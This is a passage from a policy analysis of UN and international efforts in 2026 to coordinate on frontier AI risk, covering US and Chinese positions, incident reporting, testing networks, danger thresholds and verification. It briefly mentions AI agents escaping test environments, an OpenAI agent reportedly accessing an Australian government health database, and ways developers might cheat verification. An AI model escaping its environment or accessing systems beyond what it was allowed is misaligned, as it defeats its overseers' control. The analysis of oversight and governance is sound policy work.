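| Group of 77 | Yes, strongly | Puts capacity first | Members differ |

### What the United States objects to

In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes the remark and reports that the General Assembly held the Dialogue's launch meeting the next day.

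American officials have kept to this position since. They voted against the Panel in February 2026. In Geneva in July, their representative spoke about adoption, economic growth and the use of AI in ways that preserve liberty. Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump used that phrase to describe proposals for international oversight when he addressed the General Assembly on 22 September. He compared people who warn that AI could kill everyone with those who had warned about global warming, and said he would not "stifle growth". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he repeated his opposition to global regulation on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, but conceded that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management.

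The heads of the largest American AI companies do not all agree with him. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking companies to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators full access to their laboratories. Roytburg reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported Amodei, while Jensen Huang, then head of the chip designer Nvidia, thought the fears were overblown. Trump answered on social media that the existential threat was a "hoax".

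But in the same post, Trump asserted that his administration already had great "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. His government also does some of the frontier work that it doesn't want an international body to do. His executive order of 2 June 2026, described by Tanner and colleagues, set up a classified process for deciding which models are frontier models. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release. A federal centre for AI standards also has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before companies deploy them.

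These arrangements are weaker than they sound. Trump's order rules out compulsory licensing, and Tanner and colleagues note that it does not mention testing or explain how the government would use its 30 days beyond identifying the model. It is also unclear whether this access will connect to the federal centre's evaluations. Still, the administration evidently accepts that US officials should see some models early, though it objects to foreign governments or UN officials having a say in what happens next.

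The Panel and the Dialogue have some room to work because the United States has not tried to stop other countries from meeting. It let the founding resolution pass without a vote and sent an adviser to Geneva. It might let through a UN text that described good practice in testing, provided the text created no duties and no new office. While Trump is president, it is very unlikely to sign a text that provides for international inspectors.

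The United States is also building its own coalition. At the second Pax Silica summit, held in Washington in June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI growth. Ten new partners joined the initiative itself, including Germany and the European Union. Costa Rica, which helped lead the negotiations on the UN bodies, also joined, as did El Salvador, whose ambassador co-chaired the first Dialogue eleven days later. Those governments clearly see no need to choose between the American coalition and the UN.

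### China's support for the UN and its own organisation

Chinese officials speak much more favorably about the UN than US officials do. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China called for shared global governance at the Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, while the United States rejected international controls. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, President Xi Jinping had asked for shared rules and technical standards.

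How much China would accept in practice is unclear. Shortly before the General Assembly's debate, over 20 national leaders, most of them from Europe, called for binding rules to make advanced AI safe. This seems to be the appeal in which twenty countries and the EU asked for a UN watchdog. Roytburg reports that neither China nor the United States supported it. China may have disliked the wording, or the idea of outsiders checking its laboratories.

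China can also support UN rules for now without giving up much. As long as the United States refuses binding limits, nobody will ask Chinese developers to open their data centres to inspectors, and China can present itself as the more cooperative power. Its support may still be sincere, because Chinese leaders have their own reasons to fear AI systems that nobody controls, and Xi has raised the subject directly with Trump. A specific proposal would be a better test of that support, such as a duty to report when an AI agent escapes its test environment, with the same terms for both countries.

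China has started its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, and Xi promoted it that autumn at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' sessions. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it at the 2026 conference, held from 17 to 20 July. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for deeper cooperation on innovation.

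Tanner and colleagues read this as a sign that China wants to build "an alternative institutional structure" for AI governance. The organisation could compete with the UN for developing countries' attention, since a government that can get computing power and training from Shanghai has less reason to spend months negotiating for them in New York. Safety seems to be a minor part of the Chinese plans so far. At the 2026 conference, China's economic planning agency published an action plan for AI cooperation that covers eight areas, one of which is security governance.

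A smaller Chinese project is closer to the work on frontier risk. During the AI for Good summit in Geneva, a research academy under China's industry ministry launched an initiative to pool methods and resources for evaluating large models, and invited organisations worldwide to join. If the initiative published results, the Panel could cite them to help balance its heavy use of American sources.

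### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU comes closest to answering yes to all three questions. In its Geneva statement, which the EEAS quotes, it asked for discussions based on an independent scientific baseline, to avoid a race in which "technological advances are pursued at any cost". It sees the Panel as a foundation for future governance discussions. As an example of how one system can serve good and bad ends, it said that AI that helps run a power grid can also search the grid for weaknesses.

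The EU already limits what companies may do in its market, and it will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. But it has also become more cautious about burdening its industry. In the summer of 2026 it postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, although the transparency rules took effect on 2 August as planned. Other governments could reasonably ask why they should accept international rules quickly when the EU is delaying its own.

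The United Kingdom supports the Panel and wants it to be more open about its methods, but has shown no wish to hand its testing of frontier models to the UN. This makes sense because the UK's testing institute depends on the trust of American developers, who might share less if 193 governments could see the results.

The UK has not always insisted on addressing frontier risk when doing so was inconvenient. A year after refusing to sign the Paris declaration, it endorsed the New Delhi one, which was no stronger on safety. It would probably support stronger safety language in New York, but it may not block a weak text to get it.

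### India and the Group of 77

India's priorities are clearest from the summit it hosted in February 2026, which was about spreading AI's benefits. The Panel's report illustrates why access to AI matters so much there. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease and, together with follow-up treatment, saved thousands from preventable blindness. It is easier for an Indian health minister to point to those patients than to a disaster that a safety threshold prevented.

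India also takes part in meetings that most developing countries never attend. France included it as a partner country at the G7 summit in June, along with Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt. The AI discussions there dealt largely with supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. India therefore depends less on the UN for a place in discussions of frontier risk than, say, Malawi does.

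For most of the 134 countries in the Group of 77, the UN is the main place where they can take part in AI governance, and their first priority there is capacity-building. The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, told the Dialogue that AI governance needed governments to carry out their existing commitments, with financing and measurable progress. The Panel cites figures from the UN's trade and development agency showing that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Governments without one are unlikely to have a position on when a model is too dangerous to release.

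These countries have reasons to care about frontier risk anyway. The Panel considers the global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse of AI because it has fewer resources to withstand and recover from an attack. A hospital in Lagos that loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack may wait longer for help than one in London. The Panel also counts safety institutes as capacity, and suggests that countries build national or regional ones and lend technical experts to regulators.

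This makes a bargain conceivable. The Group of 77 and China have enough votes to pass most texts in the General Assembly, and in 2025 they withheld their support for the draft resolution until it did more for developing countries. Rich governments that want a sentence on incident reporting in the common understandings might get it by paying for training and computing power, perhaps through the Global Fund on AI that Guterres has proposed. Funding is the weak point, because the United States is unenthusiastic about the whole process and most of the money would have to come from Europe, Japan, the Gulf states or China.

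### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, which have 90% of the computing power, discussed AI risk with each other in 2026, but outside the Panel and the Dialogue. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the first two meetings produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks, among other things.

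Trade officials handled much of the preparation. Before the Washington summit, US and Chinese economic officials met in New York and discussed sharing information on AI risks and warning each other early of potential threats (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

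The leaders then agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments describe these in almost identical terms, except that the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese government's text uses "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts, likens the channel to a nuclear hotline. Three days after the summit, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

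US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command", and that he wanted to prevent misunderstandings between them. Ministers meeting in Seoul in 2024 had planned to work together on these subjects, among others. The US administration, which rejects global governance, was now ready to discuss them with its main rival.

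The agreement is still limited. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead. By 17 November the next talks had not taken place, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without an agreed threshold, officials on each side must decide for themselves which failures are serious enough to report, and they may hesitate to report one that would embarrass a national champion.

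In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said China and the United States should coordinate to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. This is a Chinese account of the meeting, reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), and it mentions no progress on the incident channel.

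The talks also depend on a fragile relationship. The first AI dialogue took place within the trade consultations, so the AI talks could end if those collapse, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new American restrictions on AI chips are already testing the détente. A UN meeting has the advantage of going ahead even when two members have fallen out.

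Direct talks also have advantages. Two governments can agree faster than 193, and they can keep a newly discovered weakness secret while they fix it. They can also discuss military matters, which the UN bodies are not allowed to discuss. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two sides agreed at the Washington summit in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

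The deal between the United States and China leaves out other countries. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. A channel between the United States and China would not have warned Australia. The Center on International Cooperation suggests that the UN's processes might eventually connect this bilateral deal with the efforts of like-minded countries. For that to happen, the two governments would at least have to tell others what kinds of incident they report to each other, which neither has offered to do.

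### What the new US Congress could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, four months before the second Dialogue. This will not change how the United States votes at the UN, because the President instructs the American ambassador and Trump's term runs until January 2029, a few weeks before the first Panel members' terms end. The new majority could not join a treaty on its own, since the President has to submit treaties to the Senate, where two thirds must approve them.

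Congress has more influence over money and domestic law. It decides how much the United States pays to the UN and could set aside a contribution to the Panel. It could also make the voluntary access to new models a legal duty or require developers to report serious incidents. Trump could veto any of these measures, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. A law imposing either duty would do more to reduce frontier risk than anything the General Assembly is likely to adopt in 2027, because it would bind the companies with most of the computing power. American diplomats would also find it easier to accept an international text that required no more than US law.

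But a Democratic Congress might make the talks with China harder. CNA's analysts list shifting politics in Washington among the strains on the US-China relationship, and members of both parties have criticised sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers.

The new committee chairs don't need Trump's signature to hold hearings or to subpoena documents and testimony from AI companies, including about failures that a company has not disclosed. The Panel has no such power, but if a committee published what it obtained about an incident, the Panel could use that material in its next report.

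## Which frontier-risk tasks the UN bodies can perform

The Panel and the Dialogue can do some of the six tasks of frontier-risk coordination fairly well and others hardly at all, because the tasks require different resources and powers. Assessing what AI can do requires experts and published evidence, and the Panel has both. Testing an unreleased model would require access to the model and a secure place to work, and inspecting a data centre would require a legal right to enter. Neither body has such access or rights.

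| Task | Who does it now | What the UN bodies can do under present terms | What a bigger role would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared assessment | The Panel; the International AI Safety Report | Nearly all of it | No new mandate, but unpublished test results would help |
| Danger thresholds | Developers, each for its own models | Compare thresholds and the evidence behind them | A mandate to propose thresholds; laws or a treaty to enforce them |
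| Testing | Developers and national institutes | Spread methods, discuss published results | Access to models, secure laboratories, testing staff |
| Incident notification | Companies, national agencies and their allies | Analyse and discuss incidents afterwards | A staffed alert office; a treaty if reports are to be compulsory |
| Developer commitments | Developers; regulators in the EU and California | Compare promises with conduct | An Assembly request for regular company reports |
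| Verification | No international body | Review research on methods | A treaty with inspection rights |

### Shared assessment

The Panel can already collect evidence on dangerous capabilities, weigh it and publish a brief at any time. Its members can fix the faults of the first report themselves, including the missing citations on loss of control.

The UN bodies can't do much about evidence that developers and national institutes keep private. If the General Assembly used its September 2027 review to invite developers and institutes to share test results, companies with reassuring results would be the most willing to accept, and the Panel could underestimate the risks.

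The Panel would not need dangerous information to write its assessments. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute, summarises an article in which the institute's Canadian counterpart argues that evaluators should state the purpose and method of a test openly but withhold sensitive details, such as test questions about biological weapons and ways to bypass a model's safeguards. Criminals could misuse these details, and a developer's next model might memorise published test questions. Scientists writing an assessment need to know, for example, that a model coached novices through most of the steps in making a nerve agent, and how the testers established this, but not the steps themselves.

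### Danger thresholds

Developers mostly write their thresholds as "if-then commitments", under which a company applies a stated response if a model reaches a stated level of capability. Bengio and colleagues compare these commitments across companies.

According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached such a threshold, a "critical" level in cybersecurity. It planned to release the model broadly but to limit the most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first. The threshold changed OpenAI's release plan, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged that the model had reached it and chose the response. Another company can use the same word differently. At Microsoft, a "critical" rating leads to further review and mitigations, so a minister who hears that two companies' models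 are "critical" learns little about which is more dangerous.

Setting a common threshold requires scientists to estimate how a capability translates into harm, and then somebody with authority to make a political decision about how much risk is acceptable. At an event during the New Delhi summit, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared this with the distance that aircraft must keep from each other around a runway, which regulators set only after research, testing and simulation. Her Malaysian colleague, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises both speeches.

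The Panel can do much of the scientific work now. It could compare the companies' thresholds on one scale and report what evidence supports each. It could not tell governments to adopt one unless the Assembly relaxed the rule that the Panel's reports are "non-prescriptive", perhaps by asking it for options for governments to choose from. Many governments would resist even this, since they fought over their influence on the Panel when it could only describe the evidence.

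Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces a fuller proposal, which Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, made at a meeting in Venice in 2024. They proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself autonomously or enabling people to build weapons of mass destruction, and an "early-warning threshold" below each one. Models that stay under the threshold would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the system's design keeps the probability of harm low, and states could require independent experts to approve the case before training continues. An international body would bring national safety authorities together and ensure that every state adopted minimum precautions, including a register of models.

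The proposal is weakest where it relies on those national authorities. The Trump administration has ruled out compulsory licensing, so no US federal body could reject a safety case and stop a release. The scientists also conceded that they needed more agreement on the red lines.

The Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, which the Strategic Foresight Group proposed in Geneva, starts from what governments already do. Its study compares the United States, China, the EU, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, reports that the study found common ground on measuring frontier models, evaluating them before deployment, protecting the files that contain a trained model, and reporting incidents. This is evidence that a text on these subjects could build on existing policies. But moving from similar policies to a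 shared limit would be a big step. The United States and China both evaluate models, and neither has agreed to accept an international threshold for what its companies may release.

### Testing

The most practical result of the early summits is a network of public institutes that evaluate AI. Governments founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits "safety", and UK AISI describes a new focus on the science of evaluation and on building confidence in AI so that people adopt it.

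The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India do not belong to the network, and Kenya is the only African member.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run modest joint tests. In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* explains that the teams used two testing platforms and recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers. The aim was to calibrate their methods, since two institutes could otherwise reach different verdicts on the same model only because they had set up the test differently.

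The next exercise was closer to frontier risk. Members tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, which the Panel's first report later stressed as a weakness. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names nine participants, every member of the network except the United States. Britain, Singapore and Japan led a third exercise, on AI agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

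In July 2026 the members of the network (abbreviated NAAIMES) met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance for independent evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). It covers the choice of tests, comparable settings and scoring, record-keeping, and "elicitation", the effort to get a model's best performance. Elicitation matters for safety because a tester who asks for a computer virus only once, and clumsily, may wrongly conclude that the model cannot write one. The members plan to work on agents next.

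This work makes tests more comparable, but it falls short of what governments planned at Bletchley and Seoul. The three exercises were about testing methods, and none decided whether a company could release a model. Institutes see some new models before release, but through their own agreements with developers.

The Panel could not take over this work without laboratories, testers and the trust of developers, and doing so would be a poor use of its small budget. The UN can do more by sharing the network's methods with countries outside it, which the resolution's clause on capacity already allows. France's institute, as summarised by UK AISI, advises identifying the decision a test should inform and then starting with quick tests. That approach would suit a country with few evaluators. A health ministry in Senegal, for example, might check whether a chatbot it wants to buy gives dangerous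 answers in Wolof, and leave virology tests to UK AISI. The network's members could also brief the Panel under its current terms, which let it consult outside experts.

### Incident notification and the cryptography warning

A case from December 2026 illustrates why governments keep urgent warnings away from large forums. While testing models they had not yet released, Anthropic and OpenAI had each found flaws in part of the cryptography that keeps internet payments, passwords and messages private. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

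The public had learned of the problem three days earlier. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three US agencies warned on 2 December of discoveries affecting cryptographic systems "currently in use", though they saw no immediate and widespread threat. One of the agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers and does not share these weaknesses.

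Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He declined to name the algorithms and said that questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA". Even a close ally with full access to the channel left the decision on disclosure to the US government.

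The companies had good reasons to begin with US agencies. An attacker who learned only which algorithm was weak could use an AI model to search for a way to break it. Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and a notice to all UN members would reach several governments that run large hacking operations. These US agencies also have staff with security clearances, secure lines to allies, and influence over the networks that most need fixing.

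Anthropic had acted differently in July, when its researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. It published both findings in detail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that neither affected any system in use. Whether a company keeps a finding secret therefore depends on the finding, and a UN body could have read the July results on the day they came out.

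The national channel has drawbacks for everyone outside it. The NSA spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so it may benefit from flaws that other countries have not fixed. Nothing public suggests that it exploited these particular flaws, but officials in Nairobi or Brasília can't check that, or tell how long the US government knew about them before 2 December. They do know that the NSA wants certain encryption methods removed, including some widely used to secure websites, but the agency wrote that guidance mainly for sensitive US government systems and their contractors. The companies note that others besides American laboratories are doing this research, so somebody else may find the same flaws before slower countries have fixed them.

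A UN body could help those countries afterwards. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, according to Whitehouse, and people with up-to-date devices will get it automatically. Governments with old equipment and few specialists will take much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, whereas Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. A thematic brief by the Panel could explain, from public evidence, how fast AI is getting better at breaking cryptography and which kinds of system to replace first. The UN's telecommunications agency could help countries replace them. In May 2027 the Dialogue could discuss a rule for the next case, for instance that a discoverer who alerts its allies should tell all other governments the same day that they need to act, even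 if only the allies get the details.

An escaped AI agent requires a different kind of warning. If an agent running in one country is attacking servers in another, the second country's government mainly needs to know that the attack is happening and which machines are involved. That information is urgent but seldom very secret. Officials must be on call to send and receive it, and the Panel and the Dialogue have none. A voluntary service could start cheaply because the UN already keeps a directory of national contact points for serious cyber incidents. Compulsory reporting would need a treaty. The closest model is in public health, where governments must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency.

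Mathias Cormann, who heads the OECD, made the most developed proposal on incidents at the New Delhi event. Digital Watch reports that he considered coordinated transparency and incident reporting the most important safety infrastructure to build now. He thought a common reporting framework in the Global Partnership on AI, a group that works with the OECD, could grow into an international response centre. The proposal's weakest point is legal authority, since nobody at the event settled who would govern the centre or whether it could require companies to answer its questions. Most OECD members are also rich countries, and China is not a member, so a link to the UN would make the scheme more useful.

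Digital Watch's summary of the event also suggests protecting companies from legal and commercial penalties when they share near misses. This would bring in more reports, as it has in aviation. The protection would have to cover only the report itself, so that people harmed by a company could still bring claims against it.

### What became of the Seoul promises

In Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks with danger thresholds before the Paris summit of February 2025, and twenty eventually signed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai), had still published no framework by late 2025. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, finds that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has no published framework. It also urges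 the French company Mistral, one of the sixteen original signatories listed in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), to publish a full one.

Existing frameworks commit companies to less than they appear to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The paper acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and it assessed what companies wrote rather than what they did. But the low scores are not only a result of impossible standards, since a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every point would have scored 54%.

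Two of their findings bear on the Seoul text. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because the thresholds often use terms such as "severe" that can't be measured. For significant decisions such as pausing development, most companies wrote that they "may consider" acting, so an outsider can't tell whether a company has broken its promise.

The strongest promise companies made in Seoul was that they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and its grades reflect the judgement of seven experts, but the changes to the pledges are documented. Axios' *AI companies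 retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement.

Some of the commitments have become law. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. California requires large frontier developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation, and vague wording will make violations harder to prove. Even so, the Future of Life Institute observed that five companies published or improved frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, which suggests the laws are having some effect.

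The Panel could add a yearly public table comparing company promises, showing, for example, which companies have changed a pause pledge since the previous report and what reason they gave. It may already review what others have published about these promises, and a table presented to every government would be harder to ignore than a think tank's scorecard. The Assembly could go further and ask developers to file a short yearly account of their thresholds and any that a model had reached. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to commit to notifying authorities when a model reaches a threshold. Companies could ignore the Assembly's request, but their refusal would be public.

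New promises are more likely to come from the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, seven weeks after the second Dialogue. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities for the summit, AI as a driver of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and names Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of CERN, to lead the preparations. Safety is back in the programme after New Delhi, but "safe use" emphasises the people who use AI more than those who build it. Neither announcement mentions thresholds or testing before release.

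If governments in New York name incident reporting as a priority, the Swiss could ask companies to sign up to it in June, while the subject is fresh. If the Swiss don't, the next chance would be the 2028 summit, which Swissinfo (2026) reports will be in the United Arab Emirates.

### Verification

An inspector has to see enough to check a claim without learning trade secrets, and someone has to act if the claim is false. No international body has this role for frontier AI. METR's investigators entered OpenAI's offices in the summer of 2026 because the company invited them.

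There are several ways to check whether a developer has kept a promise to halt the training of a new model. Auditors could visit its offices and question the staff. Software could keep a tamper-evident record of each training run. Chips could log how much computing they had done, so that an inspector could compare the total with what the company had declared without seeing the model. The scientists who met in Venice proposed research on such audits, software and hardware, through funds that would eventually equal a third of all spending on AI research and development. They also suggested that countries deny market access to those who break the rules.

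The scientists' plan depends on methods that rival governments would trust, and those methods are not ready. The scientists called for international teams to develop and stress-test the methods. A third of AI research spending is also far more than any government has offered.

The twenty countries that joined the EU's September 2026 call for a UN watchdog want to create the institution first. The weakest point of their plan is membership, since the United States and China stayed out. The watchdog would need a treaty, which binds only the states that ratify it, so without those two it could inspect data centres in Europe but not OpenAI's in Texas or Alibaba's in China. The military limit is another difficulty, because if inspectors could enter only civilian data centres, a government could move a forbidden training run to a military one.

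The Panel could still help prepare for verification now by publishing a brief on which methods work, how a developer might cheat and what an inspector would need to see. This would be a review of existing research, so the Panel would not need anyone's permission. Scientists did similar work for nuclear arms control in 1976, when an expert group under the disarmament conference in Geneva began designing a worldwide network of seismic stations to detect underground explosions. When governments adopted a treaty banning all nuclear tests twenty years later, much of the method was ready.

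## Does a forum for every country weaken work on frontier risk?

The charge that the UN weakens work on frontier risk combines four claims, any of which could be true without the others. A broad agenda may leave too little time for frontier risk. A text that 193 governments can agree on may be too weak to matter. Governments may use the UN process as an excuse to skip smaller, harder talks. The UN may also take up the time of experts and officials whom other forums need.

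### Does a broad agenda crowd out frontier risk?

If including every country weakened work on frontier risk, small forums should give that risk noticeably more attention than large ones. The Geneva Dialogue's Co-Chairs listed child protection among their areas of convergence and left out frontier risk, which looks like crowding out. But the G7, with only seven member countries, had shown similar priorities three weeks earlier. The G7 commitments on AI that Tanner and colleagues describe are mainly about children, such as chatbots that adapt their language to a child's age and joint action against AI-generated sexual abuse material. In May, officials had updated the G7's scheme for developers to report on their AI risks, part of its Hiroshima AI Process, but the leaders' texts did not mention the scheme.

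The G7 did slightly better than the Dialogue because it discussed sharing information about incidents. Still, the G7's seven governments and the Dialogue's 163 delegations both settled on child safety, probably because it is popular and almost nobody objects to it, which would be true in a forum of any size. The AI summits also moved away from frontier risk, even though their hosts chose whom to invite.

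The Dialogue has only two days for many subjects, but it does not have to treat them all together. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes a roadmap with a separate annex on frontier models, covering shared risk categories, thresholds for disclosure and basic transparency requirements. Regulators would write the annex with the Panel. Specialists could negotiate it while their colleagues discussed other subjects, such as computing power for universities. The Geneva meeting produced no such roadmap, but the Co-Chairs of the New York meeting could still propose one.

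The UN's breadth has even helped the International AI Safety Report to focus, since the report left several wider subjects to the Panel in 2026.

### Does consensus produce the weakest common text?

This claim has the best support. We can test it by comparing what a small group and a large one were willing to say about the same subject in September 2026. On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched an appeal for testing before deployment, independent evaluation, common standards and work towards an international institution, according to *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). Norway's government counted 22 leaders behind the appeal, while The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) counted 21 countries.

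Over the next three days, other leaders gave General Assembly speeches that are hard to reconcile with the appeal. Nigeria's vice president said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." President Javier Milei of Argentina promised to limit the liability of companies that operate with AI agents and not to regulate preemptively. But President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye wanted a UN convention on AI. A text that Nigeria, Argentina, Türkiye and Finland could all accept would contain much less than the appeal.

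But the small group agreed on its strong text without the United States or China. Its signatories can promise to have frontier models tested, although most of them are in those two countries.

A modest text that every country accepts can also be useful if it supplies something that stronger agreements need. In the Geneva session on safe AI, Costa Rica proposed "minimal viable interoperability", which would start with shared terminology and comparable ways of classifying risk, according to an automatic transcript by the United Nations. Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition of an AI incident, Xinhua reports. Without one, if an agent leaves its test environment and its operators catch it ten minutes later, Japan might record an incident and Brazil a near miss, and nobody could tell which country had the bigger problem. California and New York have already coordinated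 their definitions for this reason, according to the experts whose discussion Tanner and colleagues summarise. Even Milei might accept a common definition, because it would not restrain any company.

The danger is that governments agree on a definition and then consider the job done. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp described a similar problem in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They argued that a central institution will put some states off if it demands a lot, but may achieve little if it demands so little that everyone joins. They warned that locking in an inadequate institution could be worse than having many separate ones.

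So far this concern is mostly a forecast about May 2027. Governments have not yet negotiated a text at the Dialogue. The Geneva Co-Chairs wrote their summary themselves, so the need for consensus does not directly explain what they left out.

### Does the UN give governments an excuse?

No government is known to have refused to join a smaller negotiation, or left one, in 2025 or 2026 on the grounds that the matter belonged at the UN. Such a case would be the best evidence that a forum for every country weakens work on frontier risk. The Paris summit comes closest, since its signatories reaffirmed the planned UN bodies in the same statement that omitted danger thresholds. But nobody there gave the UN as the reason for the omission, and the Panel and the Dialogue did not exist yet.

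The hardest talks of 2026 began while the UN process was running. The Center on International Cooperation describes AI governance that September as moving at three scales at once: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China, and the UN. The two powers agreed on their channel for AI incidents within days of the Panel's brief on loss of control. Wu reports that their summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating. If the US-China talks stall, the UN is unlikely to be the cause, because the talks depend on a shaky trade truce and the White House does not want to move them to the General Assembly.

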